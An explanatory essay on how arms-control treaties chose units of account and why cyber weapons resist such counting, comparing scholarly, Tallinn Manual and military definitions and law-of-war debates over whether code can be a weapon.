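# Defining a Cyber Weapon as a Countable Object for Arms Control

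## What an arms limit needs in order to count something

In arms control, states agree to limit, reduce or ban weapons, or to restrict what their armed forces do with them. *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) lists thirteen kinds of measure, including keeping weapons out of a region, promising not to strike first, and exchanging data about forces. Most of these do not require counting anything, but a numerical limit such as "no more than 700" is meaningless until both sides know what is being counted.

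An agreement's unit of account is the thing it counts, such as a launcher, a warhead or a ton of warship. Cyber weapons (roughly, the software and techniques that states use to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems) have no agreed unit. Reinhold and Reuter point out that they lack even a consistent international classification, so there is no basis for a definition that could support limits or reporting duties. Anyone who wants to cap the number of powerful AI models, or define where one dangerous AI capability begins and ends, faces a similar problem.

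The older treaties suggest that tanks and missiles, like software, have no natural unit for counting. Negotiators chose each unit, often after a long argument, and knowingly accepted distortions.

### Units in past treaties

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their fleets of capital ships (battleships and other large, heavily gunned warships). If the treaty had capped only the number of ships, a country could have gained an advantage by building bigger ones, so the main limits were on total tonnage. The official text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), gives 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy.

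A ship's weight depends on what is aboard. The obvious method was to weigh each ship with some fraction of its fuel and stores, but the Americans objected because their ships needed extra fuel to cross the Pacific, and it would have counted against their allowance. The compromise was "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war, with its crew, ammunition and stores but no fuel or reserve boiler water. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, points out that no ship was ever in that condition. Ships already afloat also kept the figures their own navies had given them, so the totals combined weights measured in different ways. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, the earliest date its text allowed.

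Fifty years after the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union chose to count launchers. The 1972 *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, produced by their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines. When the two countries signed it, the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBMs and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction.

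The agreement counted launchers rather than warheads because each side checked the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and a missile silo is much harder to hide from a satellite than a warhead inside a nose cone. It put no limit on how many warheads one missile could carry, so a launcher counted as one whether its missile carried one warhead or several. According to the U.S. State Department's *Limitation of strategic offensive arms, interim agreement and protocol* (1972), the agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972 for a five-year term, so it ran out in October 1977.

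The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, used written descriptions to define the equipment it limited. It covers five categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and combat helicopters (UK Foreign Office, 1993). A later agreement to adapt the treaty, hosted by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), records the overall ceilings, which include 40,000 tanks and 13,600 combat aircraft. To count as a battle tank, a tracked vehicle must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. Military science does not fix the weight at which a vehicle becomes a tank, so the drafters had to choose one, and a vehicle half a tonne below it is not counted as a tank.

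Russia withdrew from the CFE treaty on 7 November 2023. The same day, Sullivan (2023) announced in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* that the United States would suspend its obligations from 7 December, and NATO said its members in the treaty intended to do the same for as long as necessary. The treaty's ceilings therefore have little practical force.

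The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The parties counted the warheads actually mounted on missiles, but they counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, even though a bomber can carry 16 to 20. This is a counting rule, a convention that fixes how many units an object counts as even if the true number differs.

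The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains why the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the parties agreed on an arbitrary number instead. The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that, with bombers counted this way, the treaty might not force any cut in deployed warheads. That is a fair objection to the advertised size of the reduction, but a weaker one to the rule, since a count of loaded weapons would usually have come to zero, which understates what a bomber can carry even more than one does.

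Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That left the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals (Averre, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward new limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

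The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets the permitted number of weapons at zero, so its drafters didn't have to work out how many mustard gas shells equal one sarin bomb. They still had to decide which chemicals are weapons, and many toxic chemicals are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. If the treaty only listed banned substances, it would either ban chlorine for water treatment by including it or allow it as a weapon by leaving it out.

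So the Convention defines its object by purpose. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The definition also covers munitions and equipment made specifically to cause harm with such chemicals. Separate lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. Quantity is treated as evidence of intent, but the way a chemical is held matters too, since a few tonnes of chlorine are ordinary at a waterworks but would need explaining if they were in artillery shells. The Convention is still in force, and Reinhold and Reuter record that its inspectorate reported the destruction of all declared stockpiles in the summer of 2023.

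### Five tests for a unit

These cases yield five tests for any proposed unit. No historical unit fully passed all five, so passing is a matter of degree.

*Membership* is the question of whether an item belongs to the limited category. SALT I defined ICBMs well, as missiles able to fly further than the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, later put that distance at 5,500 kilometres. In the SALT I negotiations, the Soviet side would not accept a common definition of "heavy" missiles, so the Americans could only declare that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. Treaties seem to work better with a precise definition, even an arbitrary one, than with a sensible but vague one.

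An arms limit also needs a test of *identity*, to determine whether two things are one unit or two. The answer is less obvious when a missile is stored in pieces. Under New START, the first stage of a missile kept in stages counted as the whole missile, so upper stages stored elsewhere added nothing to the count. A launch canister counted as holding a missile from the moment it left the plant that loaded it, whether or not anyone had looked inside. This test is much easier to apply to physical objects, because a missile can be in only one place at a time and the parties could mark each one with its own identifier.

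A unit also needs *stability over time*. States repair and upgrade their weapons, so a treaty has to define when a changed item is still the same item. SALT I allowed both sides to modernise their silos if the dimensions did not grow "significantly", which the negotiators agreed meant by no more than 10 to 15 percent. New START also specified that a silo began to count when its door was first in place and closed, and a mobile launcher when it first left the factory.

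*Rough equivalence* requires one unit to be worth about as much as another. It never holds exactly, and negotiators usually compensate with a second limit. The Washington treaty limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, in addition to the national totals. The 1991 START I treaty counted a missile and its launcher together as one unit, but the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* text also caps each side's total throw-weight, the mass its missiles can send toward their targets, at 3,600 tonnes. Limits on size can also change what countries build. The Washington powers failed to agree on how many cruisers each could have, so they limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and that ceiling soon became the standard design.

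The last requirement is *checkability before use*. The other side has to be able to count the items before they are used, because an arms limit that works only after an attack does not serve its purpose. New START provided for 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Reinhold and Reuter point out that definitions of cyber weapons based on the target, the purpose and the intended damage do not meet this requirement, because nobody can apply them until someone has used the malware.

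A ceiling above zero needs all five requirements, but a complete ban can do without identity and equivalence, as the chemical weapons case shows, because the permitted total is zero under any counting method.

### One intrusion and the names of its parts

The candidate units for cyber weapons have technical names, and an invented example is the quickest way to learn them.

Suppose a state wants to be able to stop the pumps at a foreign water company. The company's staff log in from home through a gateway server, and the software on that server has a flaw. If someone enters a username far longer than the programmers expected, the surplus text spills into a part of memory that controls what the server does next. A flaw like this, which lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend, is a *vulnerability*. The software's maker does not know about it, which makes it a *zero-day*.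 The state's engineers write a short program that sends an overlong username with just the right contents, and the server starts to obey them. That program is an *exploit*. (People also use "zero-day" for an exploit of such a flaw.)

The exploit gives the team a moment of control. To keep it, they install a small program that restarts whenever the server does and contacts them for instructions. This program is an *implant*, malicious code that sits on a particular system to keep access to it or control it. The team then uses stolen passwords to copy the implant to the two computers that engineers use to run the pumps. The stolen passwords are the *propagation method*, the way the code travels to its target. On one of those computers, the team adds a component that can stop the pumps. This is the *payload*, the part that produces the intended effect. All of this code is *malware*, the general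 word for malicious software.

The team used an *attack framework*, a reusable toolkit for building, delivering and controlling malicious code. The framework alters each copy of the implant slightly to keep antivirus software from recognising it, so the three implants are three different files. A security analyst would call them three *samples* of one *malware family*, because they share most of their code. Everything the team does against the water company, from first probing the gateway to stopping the pumps, is one *operation*. If the team then does the same to eleven more companies, the linked series is a *campaign*.

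At the end of that campaign, the state has used one vulnerability, one exploit and one framework. Over twelve operations, it has also installed 36 implants, each a separate sample of the same family. Under a treaty that allowed each side ten cyber weapons, the state would be well within the limit if exploits were counted but far over it if implants were.

Dual use makes the membership test harder too. The water company might hire a security firm to attack its own gateway and report the weak points, and the firm could run the same exploit from the same framework. The only difference would be the company's permission, which doesn't change the files. An inspector can ask whether a firm's stock of chlorine fits its business, but can't judge the purpose of an exploit by counting copies, because the tester and the attacker each need only one and can make a thousand more at almost no cost.

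## Defining a cyber weapon by purpose or by effect

Before two states can count their cyber weapons, they have to agree on which programs qualify. No treaty settles this, so the definitions come from scholars, legal experts and military staffs. They disagree mainly about whether a program is a weapon because of the aim of the people who hold it or because of the effect it can have on a target. Lawyers also dispute whether code can be a weapon under the law of war, but states could limit a kind of software without resolving that dispute.

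### Four definitions

*Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) gives an early and still influential definition. As the National Security Archive gives it, a cyber weapon is computer code that someone uses or designs in order to harm living beings, structures or systems, or to threaten them with harm. The harm can be physical, mental or functional. Including functional harm makes the definition broad, because it covers a program that stops a computer from doing its job without breaking anything. Whether harmful code counts as a weapon depends on the aim behind it. If a programmer's mistake crashes a hospital's computers, the faulty code isn't a weapon, but code written to crash them is, even if it never runs.

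Rid and McBurney also place these weapons on a spectrum. In a passage quoted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *On Cyberwar Hype*, they compare the generic, low-potential tools at one end to paintball guns, which are easy to buy and look more dangerous than they are. The high-potential weapons at the other end are more like missiles that home in on a radar, and they need intelligence about a specific target, heavy investment and a long lead time. Rid and McBurney argue that greater destructive potential means fewer possible targets.

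That trade-off is looser than they suggest. Herbert Lin records in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that in August 2012, six months after their article appeared, an attack wiped the data and operating systems of 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Office computers are a common type of target. The spectrum is still hard to use for counting, since a paintball gun and a missile would each count as one item.

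The Tallinn Manual, a study of international law and cyber operations that independent experts wrote for a NATO research centre, defines cyber weapons by their effects instead. It describes them as means of cyber warfare that are "by design, use, or intended use capable of causing" injury or death to people, or damage to or destruction of objects. Brown and Metcalf, who both advised American military cyber commands on the law, explain in *Easier Said Than Done* (2014) that under the Manual, destroying data is an attack only if it leads to injury or physical damage, or affects whether the system works.

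Lin's wider definition covers applications of information technology designed to have particular negative effects on a target's systems or information. These can be effects on *integrity* (altering data or the way a computer operates), *availability* (taking away a service that users expect), or *confidentiality* (exposing information that users expect to stay secret). Because it covers confidentiality, the definition includes spying tools, even ones that cannot damage anything. Lin also separates effect from purpose, using the example of a gun, which has the same effect on a body whether a police officer or a criminal fires it. A program that meets the definition therefore counts even if it is used with good intentions.

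The U.S. Defense Department, which prefers the word "capability", has the widest definition. According to *The Second Amendment and Cyber Weapons* (Kallberg, 2018), the department means any "device, computer program, or technique" designed "to create an effect in or through cyberspace". The effect need not be harmful. The glossary entry *cyberspace capability* from NIST, the U.S. standards agency, draws on a Defense Department manual and leaves out the word "technique", an omission that matters for attacks that involve no special software.

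The department does not regard everything in this category as a weapon. In U.S. Strategic Command's glossary, *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009), an offensive capability becomes a weapon through a process that includes testing, safeguards and trained operators. General James Cartwright applied the same rule to code available "in the wild" in *Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations*, a memorandum to the American military's senior commanders. American forces had to assess the code's effects and train crews before considering it "weaponized".

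This definition depends on administrative status, which suits an army that wants to know what its own units may use. The USSTRATCOM lexicon has an entry on identifying weapons for inventory control by attributes such as a file's name, size and creation date. This definition would not work in a treaty, because a state that never certified its code would have no weapons to declare.

### Four hard cases

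The definitions agree about code that destroys machinery. They come apart on more ordinary tools.

Low Orbit Ion Cannon is a free program that lets a person with almost no technical skill help flood a website with traffic until it can't answer its real users, which is called a denial-of-service attack. Brown and Metcalf note that the program may crash a service but, except in unusual circumstances, cannot cause physical damage. Lin's definition covers the program because it affects availability, and the Defense Department's covers it easily. Rid and McBurney's wording also covers it because it causes functional harm, although Rid, interviewed for The Register's *The cyber-weapons paradox*, dismissed the damage such tools do as "second order".

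The Tallinn definition would normally exclude the program, since it hurts nobody and breaks nothing. But Brown and Metcalf point out that the Manual gives a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, as an example of a cyber means of warfare. Attackers often use botnets for this kind of flooding. So the Manual's experts seem to have had a broader category in mind than their definition covers.

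An espionage implant that could also delete data is harder to classify. Poison Ivy, another free program, lets a remote operator control someone else's computer, browse its files, record keystrokes and steal passwords, and its users can add components of their own. Rid and McBurney's definition excludes the program if the operator uses it to copy documents, because copying causes none of the harms they list, but the same file is a weapon under their definition if the operator intends to wipe the disk.

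Under the Tallinn definition, the same implant could count as a weapon on one computer but not on another, depending on what it could damage there. Deleting a customer list would probably not qualify, but deleting the files that a pump controller needs to run probably would. Brown and Metcalf give the example of a remote access tool on an industrial control system, which an attacker could use to raise the pressure in a gas pipeline until it explodes.

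Lin's definition avoids this problem by counting the implant in both places. This makes sense because, as Lin observes, a victim who discovers an intrusion usually can't be certain whether it is meant to spy or to destroy. But a limit on cyber weapons would then also limit espionage, which most states practise and none has agreed to give up.

By contrast, the U.S. Air Force's 2011 regulation on legal reviews excluded software "solely intended to provide access" to an adversary's computer for collecting data. Brown and Metcalf find no logical basis for the exception, because spying and attack often involve identical techniques and spying usually prepares the way for attack. "Solely" is also hard to apply to a program that can delete files as easily as it copies them.

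The definitions split differently over a penetration-testing tool of the kind a hired security firm uses. Under a purpose test, the tool doesn't count as a weapon while the tester holds it, but it does when an attacker downloads a copy. Lin counts it as a weapon in both cases, and describes helping defenders test themselves as perhaps the most important beneficial use of cyber weapons. The Tallinn definition would count it only if it could do damage.

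The Defense Department's definition is broader still. Kallberg discusses port scanners, programs that check which of a computer's connection points respond. An attacker can use one to map a network, and an office worker can use one to install a printer. A scan damages nothing, but USSTRATCOM lists collecting information about a target among the effects a capability can have. A count based on this definition could include tools that every network administrator routinely uses.

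A stolen password is especially hard to classify as a weapon. In April 2000, a man used login details he had kept from a former job to flood the town of Maroochy Shire, Australia, with sewage. He had worked for the company that installed the sewage system and had failed to get a job with the local authority. He caused physical damage without using malware. In 2008, a young man got into the personal email of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for U.S. vice president, by researching the answers to her password-recovery questions. Brown and Metcalf find it very difficult to identify a "thing" in such a case that a lawyer could have reviewed beforehand as a weapon.

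A password isn't computer code, so Rid and McBurney's definition doesn't cover it. It also isn't an application of information technology in Lin's sense, although Lin accepts that a person with remote access can sometimes do the job of a payload. The sewage spill is the kind of effect the Tallinn definition requires, but the definition also requires a "means" that caused it. The Defense Department's definition includes the attack if "technique" is in the text and probably excludes it if the text mentions only devices and programs. But the parties to a treaty that included techniques would have to count something a person can memorize.

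### Deciding before anyone uses the code

Herr and Rosenzweig (2015), in *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, object to definitions that classify a tool by the effects of its use, with the Tallinn Manual as their main example. Governments decide whether to manufacture, sell or stockpile a tool before it is used, so a definition that can be applied only after use can't guide those decisions.

This objection is decisive against any test that can be applied only after damage occurs. It applies less well to the Tallinn wording, which also covers what a tool is capable of "by design" or "intended use", because engineers could examine a program's design on a test bench without attacking anyone. Brown and Metcalf make the opposite complaint, that the definition includes tools whose owners never intend to use them destructively.

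They propose a purpose test instead, under which a weapon is an object that someone designed, and developed or obtained, for "the primary purpose of killing, maiming, injuring, damaging or destroying". Their example is the folding shovel that armies issue to infantry. Soldiers learn to fight with it, and an American soldier killed two enemy soldiers with one in Korea in 1951, but the army buys it for digging and so does not review it as a weapon.

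A test based on purpose avoids Herr and Rosenzweig's objection only for the owner. An army knows why it bought a shovel or commissioned a program before it first uses either. A rival checking compliance doesn't know this, and can't infer an implant's purpose from its quantity, as it could with a suspiciously large stock of chlorine. A state could even take an implant off the list by reassigning it from a military unit to an intelligence agency, without changing its code.

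Kallberg argues that if a purpose test lets intended use turn ordinary software into a weapon, the law in effect punishes people retroactively, which the U.S. Constitution forbids. The argument seems weak. If a law already makes it an offence to hold a tool with harmful intent, nobody is punished for something that was legal at the time. Proving intent in practice is a much more serious problem.

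Herr and Rosenzweig divide malicious software into parts and classify it as a weapon only if its payload can cause destructive digital or physical effects. An inspector could in principle establish that before the software is used. But an owner can install the payload late, so an implant could pass inspection and become destructive soon afterward. Poison Ivy accepts new components after it is in place, and Lin notes that an operator with a communications channel can update a payload remotely.

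### A test based on technical features

In 2021, Reinhold and Reuter published the most detailed attempt to identify cyber weapons before they are used. They thought Herr's approach was useful but that it did not explain how to measure what a payload can do. Their model borrows from export control, where a company that wants to sell sensitive goods abroad must give officials technical details, which the officials compare with agreed thresholds.

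An examiner uses whatever documents, source code or finished programs are available to assess sixteen parameters, which cover a weapon from production to its eventual consequences. They include whether the developers tailored the code to a selected target, whether they tested it in a dedicated facility, and whether it has a "kill switch" that can stop it spreading. The examiner answers yes, no, partially or unknown for each parameter.

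The examiner then uses groups of these answers to place the software on seven scales, which Reinhold and Reuter call indicators. Most parameters affect more than one indicator.

| Indicator | What the examiner judges |
|---|---|
| Means of propagation | Whether the code spreads toward a chosen target or at random |
| Autonomy | How far people, rather than built-in rules, direct it |
| Controllability | Whether people decide when the payload runs and can stop it |
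| Required infrastructure | How much outside support it needs, such as control servers |
| Quality of penetration measures | How rare its exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them are |
| Direct payload effect | The greatest impact that its developers programmed it to have |
| Unintended effects | How well they tested it and prepared for things going wrong |

Finally, the examiner weighs the whole pattern and decides, without using a score, whether the software is a weapon. The decision also needs a legal threshold. States have not agreed on one, so Reinhold and Reuter borrow a shortened form of the Tallinn test, which requires that the software be technically capable of injuring or killing people, or of damaging or destroying objects.

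Reinhold and Reuter tried the model on three programs. Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It released its payload only where it found a specific configuration of industrial equipment. TRISIS, also called TRITON, was found in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant, where it could manipulate the system that responds to dangerous faults. Nearly all the answers for these two programs were "yes" or "partially", and they judged both to be cyber weapons.

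The third program was Emotet. Criminals spread it through deceptive emails, and its operators sold access to the infected computers. It used no zero-day exploits and had no particular target. Reinhold and Reuter concluded that it was not a cyber weapon and likened it to a tool for "digital vandalism". They presume the same of NotPetya, self-spreading malware that caused economic damage to industrial facilities in the United States and elsewhere.

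Reinhold and Reuter accept that Emotet can cause damage, and they cite a reported case in which an infection harmed hardware by overheating it. Under the threshold they borrow, that should make Emotet at least a candidate, but they exclude it because it lacks tailoring and control. A treaty with this test would leave out reckless weapons while counting careful ones, so a state could shorten its list by omitting the safeguards that protect bystanders.

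The answers are also less objective than the format suggests. For Stuxnet, Reinhold and Reuter answer "yes" on the kill switch, but in their notes they write in one place that Stuxnet had no dedicated switch and in another that it had a faulty one. They also answer "yes" on the testing facility, reasoning that one probably existed. Another parameter is whether the developers built the software for strategic goals, including future conflicts, which is a question of purpose that can't be determined from the code alone.

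Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge some of the limits. They chose programs whose status already seemed fairly clear, and they present the results as an illustration rather than a validation. They used reports that security analysts published after the incidents, assuming that an export office could have obtained similar details earlier. This assumption is reasonable for a company applying for a licence, which has to cooperate, but a military rival has no comparable reason to hand over its code. Since each state may set its own threshold, two states could also examine the same program and reach different verdicts.

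### What each definition would admit to a count

The table applies the definitions to the four hard cases. The entries for Reinhold and Reuter extend their model to tools they did not assess.

| Definition | Denial-of-service tool | Spying implant that could delete data | Penetration-testing tool | Stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rid and McBurney | Yes, as a low-potential weapon | Only if the aim is harm | Only if the aim is harm | No |
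| Tallinn Manual | Usually no | If deletion would stop a system working or cause physical harm | Only if it can do such damage | Unclear |
| Lin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defense Department "capability" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if techniques count |
| Reinhold and Reuter | Probably no | Only if tailored and able to cause damage | Probably no | No |

The hypothetical attack on twelve water companies shows how far the totals could differ. Lin's definition would count the exploit, all 36 implants and the components that stop the pumps. The Defense Department's would also count the attack framework and a great deal of software that security firms hold for legitimate work. Rid and McBurney's would count any code the team built or used to do harm from the day it formed the plan, a date only the team would know.

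A definition that requires destructive capability gives a much shorter list, possibly just the components that stop the pumps. It would be the easiest to negotiate because it excludes most espionage and security testing, but it would also be easy to evade. The team could install its 36 implants, keep the destructive component on a computer at home, and send it out on the morning of the attack. Until then, nothing on the water companies' networks would count as a weapon.

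## Whether code is a weapon under the law of war

Military lawyers already have to decide whether particular code is a weapon, because the law of war requires many states to check whether new weapons are lawful before using them. The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances.

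The protocol does not define the three terms. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) reconstructs their usual meaning from treaties and military manuals. A *weapon* is the part of a system that causes the injury or damage. *Means of warfare* covers weapons and the equipment designed for using them, such as the radar that guides a missile. A *method of warfare* is a way of fighting, including its tactics and procedures. High-altitude bombing is a method, and so is starving a population, which doesn't need a weapon.

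The United States has not joined the protocol, although it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. The prevailing view is that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, requires even states outside the protocol to review new means of warfare. Biller and Schmitt don't think this duty extends to methods. If they are right, a state outside the protocol could lawfully skip reviewing code that counts only as part of a method.

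Whether code is a weapon also matters to neutral countries. A 1907 Hague convention forbids states at war to move munitions across neutral territory, but it doesn't oblige neutrals to stop them using telegraph and telephone lines. Code on its way to a target almost always passes through other countries' networks. *Is 'Cyberwar' Fought with Weapons?* (Cohen, Völkerrechtsblog, 2021) points out that treating code as a means of warfare would make it virtually impossible to use without breaking the law of neutrality.

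### The argument that code is only a message

Schmitt was the general editor of the Tallinn Manual, whose second edition (*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, 2017) treats destructive malware as a weapon. In 2019, he and Biller, a U.S. Air Force lawyer, argued that no code can be a weapon.

They argue that something is a weapon in the legal sense only if it was designed to cause harm. A soldier who picks up a rock and hits an enemy with it has caused an injury without using a weapon, but a club made for hitting people is a weapon. Without this condition, they argue, the category would be so broad that the rules about weapons would lose their meaning.

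An object designed to do harm must have some way of doing it, which Biller and Schmitt call a damage mechanism. They compare the mechanisms of accepted weapons, from blunt force, penetration and blast to heat, electricity, radiation, chemicals and disease, to find what they have in common. Most transfer energy to the target, but germs and some poisons don't, so energy transfer can't be the defining feature. Immediate or visible harm can't be the defining feature either, because a small radiological device may make people ill only years later.

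This process of elimination leaves two requirements. A weapon must cause death, injury, damage or destruction, and it must do so directly, without any intermediary device or action. Biller and Schmitt call this a "terminal effect". When someone sets off a roadside bomb with a mobile phone, only the bomb is a weapon, because its blast does the harm.

Code fails the directness condition, in their view, because it is a set of instructions that another machine has to carry out. Stuxnet sent instructions to the equipment that controlled Iran's centrifuges, and the centrifuges were then damaged by spinning too fast. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers also sent instructions, but by operating the controls remotely in real time rather than through prewritten code. Even when malware deletes data, the target computer carries out the deletion, though the step is too quick to notice.

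Biller and Schmitt compare this to an air traffic controller who tells a pilot with a faulty altimeter that the plane is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The plane crashes short of the runway. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the false message a weapon.

They conclude that neither code nor the equipment that sends it is a weapon or a means of warfare, a result they admit is counterintuitive. A cyber operation can still be a method of warfare if its purpose is to harm or interfere with the enemy, since a method doesn't need a weapon. They think "method" also describes cyber operations better, because people already name them by technique, such as phishing, and operators sometimes rewrite their code during an operation, much as soldiers adjust their tactics. The rules on targeting would still apply, so the conclusion doesn't permit attacks on civilians.

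Biller and Schmitt also point out that Thomas Rid, who co-authored the influential 2012 definition, proposed in 2017 that everyone stop using the term "cyber weapons" because the analogy with weapons was breaking down.

### Replies to the argument

The argument depends on a clear line between a weapon that acts on its target and a target that reacts to a message, but that line would exclude some accepted weapons. In *Cyber Capabilities Are Not Weapons of War?*, Fidler gives the example of smallpox, where much of the severe illness comes from the immune system's overreaction to the virus. If harm that the target's own systems produce counts as indirect, smallpox fails the test too, yet nobody doubts that it can be a biological weapon.

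Fidler suggests taking indirect effects into account, but he doesn't find the biological analogy persuasive. States banned biological weapons out of a revulsion that cyber operations have not so far provoked. That may explain why there is no similar ban on malware, but it doesn't show that everything accepted as a weapon does its harm directly.

The Taser, which appears in Biller and Schmitt's own survey, is another awkward case. Its current overwhelms the nervous system's natural signals and makes the victim's muscles contract, which is fairly close to feeding a machine false instructions. They could reply that the current acts on the body physically and not as a message, but that seems to make the transfer of energy the defining feature, which they had already rejected.

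Cohen objects that a single label for all cyber tools is too simple, and that physical weapons are the wrong standard because code almost always causes physical damage indirectly, through one or two intermediate steps. She instead classifies code as a means of warfare if it can start the harmful process without human intervention and its makers intend it to cause real harm, as with Stuxnet. She treats a tool that only gives an operator access, leaving the operator to do the damage manually, as part of a method of warfare.

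This is closer to how people ordinarily think about weapons, but it would produce an odd count. In the hypothetical attack on the water companies, a component that stops the pumps at a set time would be a means of warfare. If a team member instead stopped them by typing commands through the implant, the attack would be a method of warfare and no weapon would be counted, although the pumps would stop either way.

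### How reviewers and governments treat code

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* classifies a tool by its effects on the target, whether direct or indirect. It counts a loss of function as damage if the loss is permanent or requires repair, so code that disables a computer without physically damaging it can qualify as a weapon. According to Biller and Schmitt, all of the manual's experts regarded malware as a weapon. A majority also held that when a network splits malware into packets and only some of them cross a neutral country, those packets are components of a weapon.

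*Scenario 22*, from CCDCOE, the NATO research centre for which the experts wrote the manual, applies both views to an invented case. A state uses a botnet of thousands of hijacked computers to flood the network of an enemy's emergency services with traffic, which damages a third of the computers there and leads to deaths. On the conventional view, the botnet is a means of warfare and the flooding is the method, so the attack involves one weapon. On Biller and Schmitt's view, which CCDCOE calls "novel", the botnet and the flooding are both part of one method, so the attack involves no weapon.

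In 2011 the U.S. Air Force began to require legal reviews of "cyber capabilities" as well as weapons. Brown and Metcalf objected that the rule, read literally, demanded a new review whenever a programmer changed a line of code, which could happen many times a day. They could not find a workable exemption for small edits. A numerical threshold, such as one percent of the lines, doesn't measure whether an edit changes what the program does. If the threshold depends on judgment, a lawyer still has to look at each edit to decide whether it needs a review.

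The replacement, the U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018), exempts any "minor modification", meaning a change that is necessary to deploy, use, control or recover the software but doesn't alter its intended effects. This effectively treats an edited program as the same item as long as its intended effects are unchanged. Like other tests of purpose, it works only for the owner, because a foreign inspector would see only that the file had changed.

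The 2018 instruction also describes cyber capabilities as "neither weapons nor nonlethal weapons", as a Pentagon directive uses those terms. Reviewers must still check, as they would for a weapon, whether any rule bans the tool, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. Biller and Schmitt read this wording, and the British military's similar preference for "capabilities", as a sign that some governments are reluctant to call code a weapon. They acknowledge that no state has publicly explained its choice of words, so the evidence is thin.

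Brown and Metcalf give examples besides the Sarah Palin case in which a reviewer would find no weapon to review. In the simplest, an old office prank, someone tapes sheets of black paper into a loop and feeds it endlessly through a fax machine, which ties up the victim's line and uses up all the toner. In a war this could cut off an enemy's communications, but a lawyer reviewing it would have to decide whether the weapon was the telephone, the fax machine or the paper.

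In 2011, hackers attacked the security firm HBGary by typing a web address that made the company's server return its list of users and scrambled passwords. They worked out two executives' passwords, which gave them control of the company's email, and then used a known flaw in an unpatched server to delete the company's backups. Brown and Metcalf call the attack economically devastating but can't identify a clearly definable weapon in it. They use "command line tactics" for a related problem, in which an intruder does damage with ordinary administrator commands.

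They propose reserving weapon reviews for the few tools whose primary purpose is destruction, and otherwise reviewing each planned operation's target, tool and technique together. Their definition still covers Stuxnet, so they don't go as far as Biller and Schmitt. But they accept that cyber might become the only kind of military operation in which a state could cause substantial physical harm without a weapon.

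The governments that have taken a position mostly leave the question open or side with the Tallinn experts. Austria's 2024 position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, counts software as a means of warfare if it is used, designed or intended for an attack. Australia was more cautious in 2020, saying that a cyber capability "could, in certain circumstances" be a weapon, means or method, according to CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*. The United States said in 2012, in a position also recorded by CCDCOE, that states should review weapons "including those that employ a cyber capability", which could equally mean malware or a missile with a computer in it.

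Cohen found that most published positions mention cyber "means and methods" together without explaining how to tell them apart. Most governments have no public position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that do.

### Counting means and counting methods

If Biller and Schmitt are right, the law of war does not define an object that arms control could count. They stress that a method is a category of operations, not a single operation, so a state that reviews its methods needs to review phishing only once, no matter how many phishing operations it runs. The campaign against twelve water companies would involve perhaps two or three methods, and a campaign against twelve hundred could involve the same number. A ceiling on methods would limit the variety of a state's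 techniques but not how much harm it could do with them. A state also could not prove that it had given up a method, because a method is partly knowledge.

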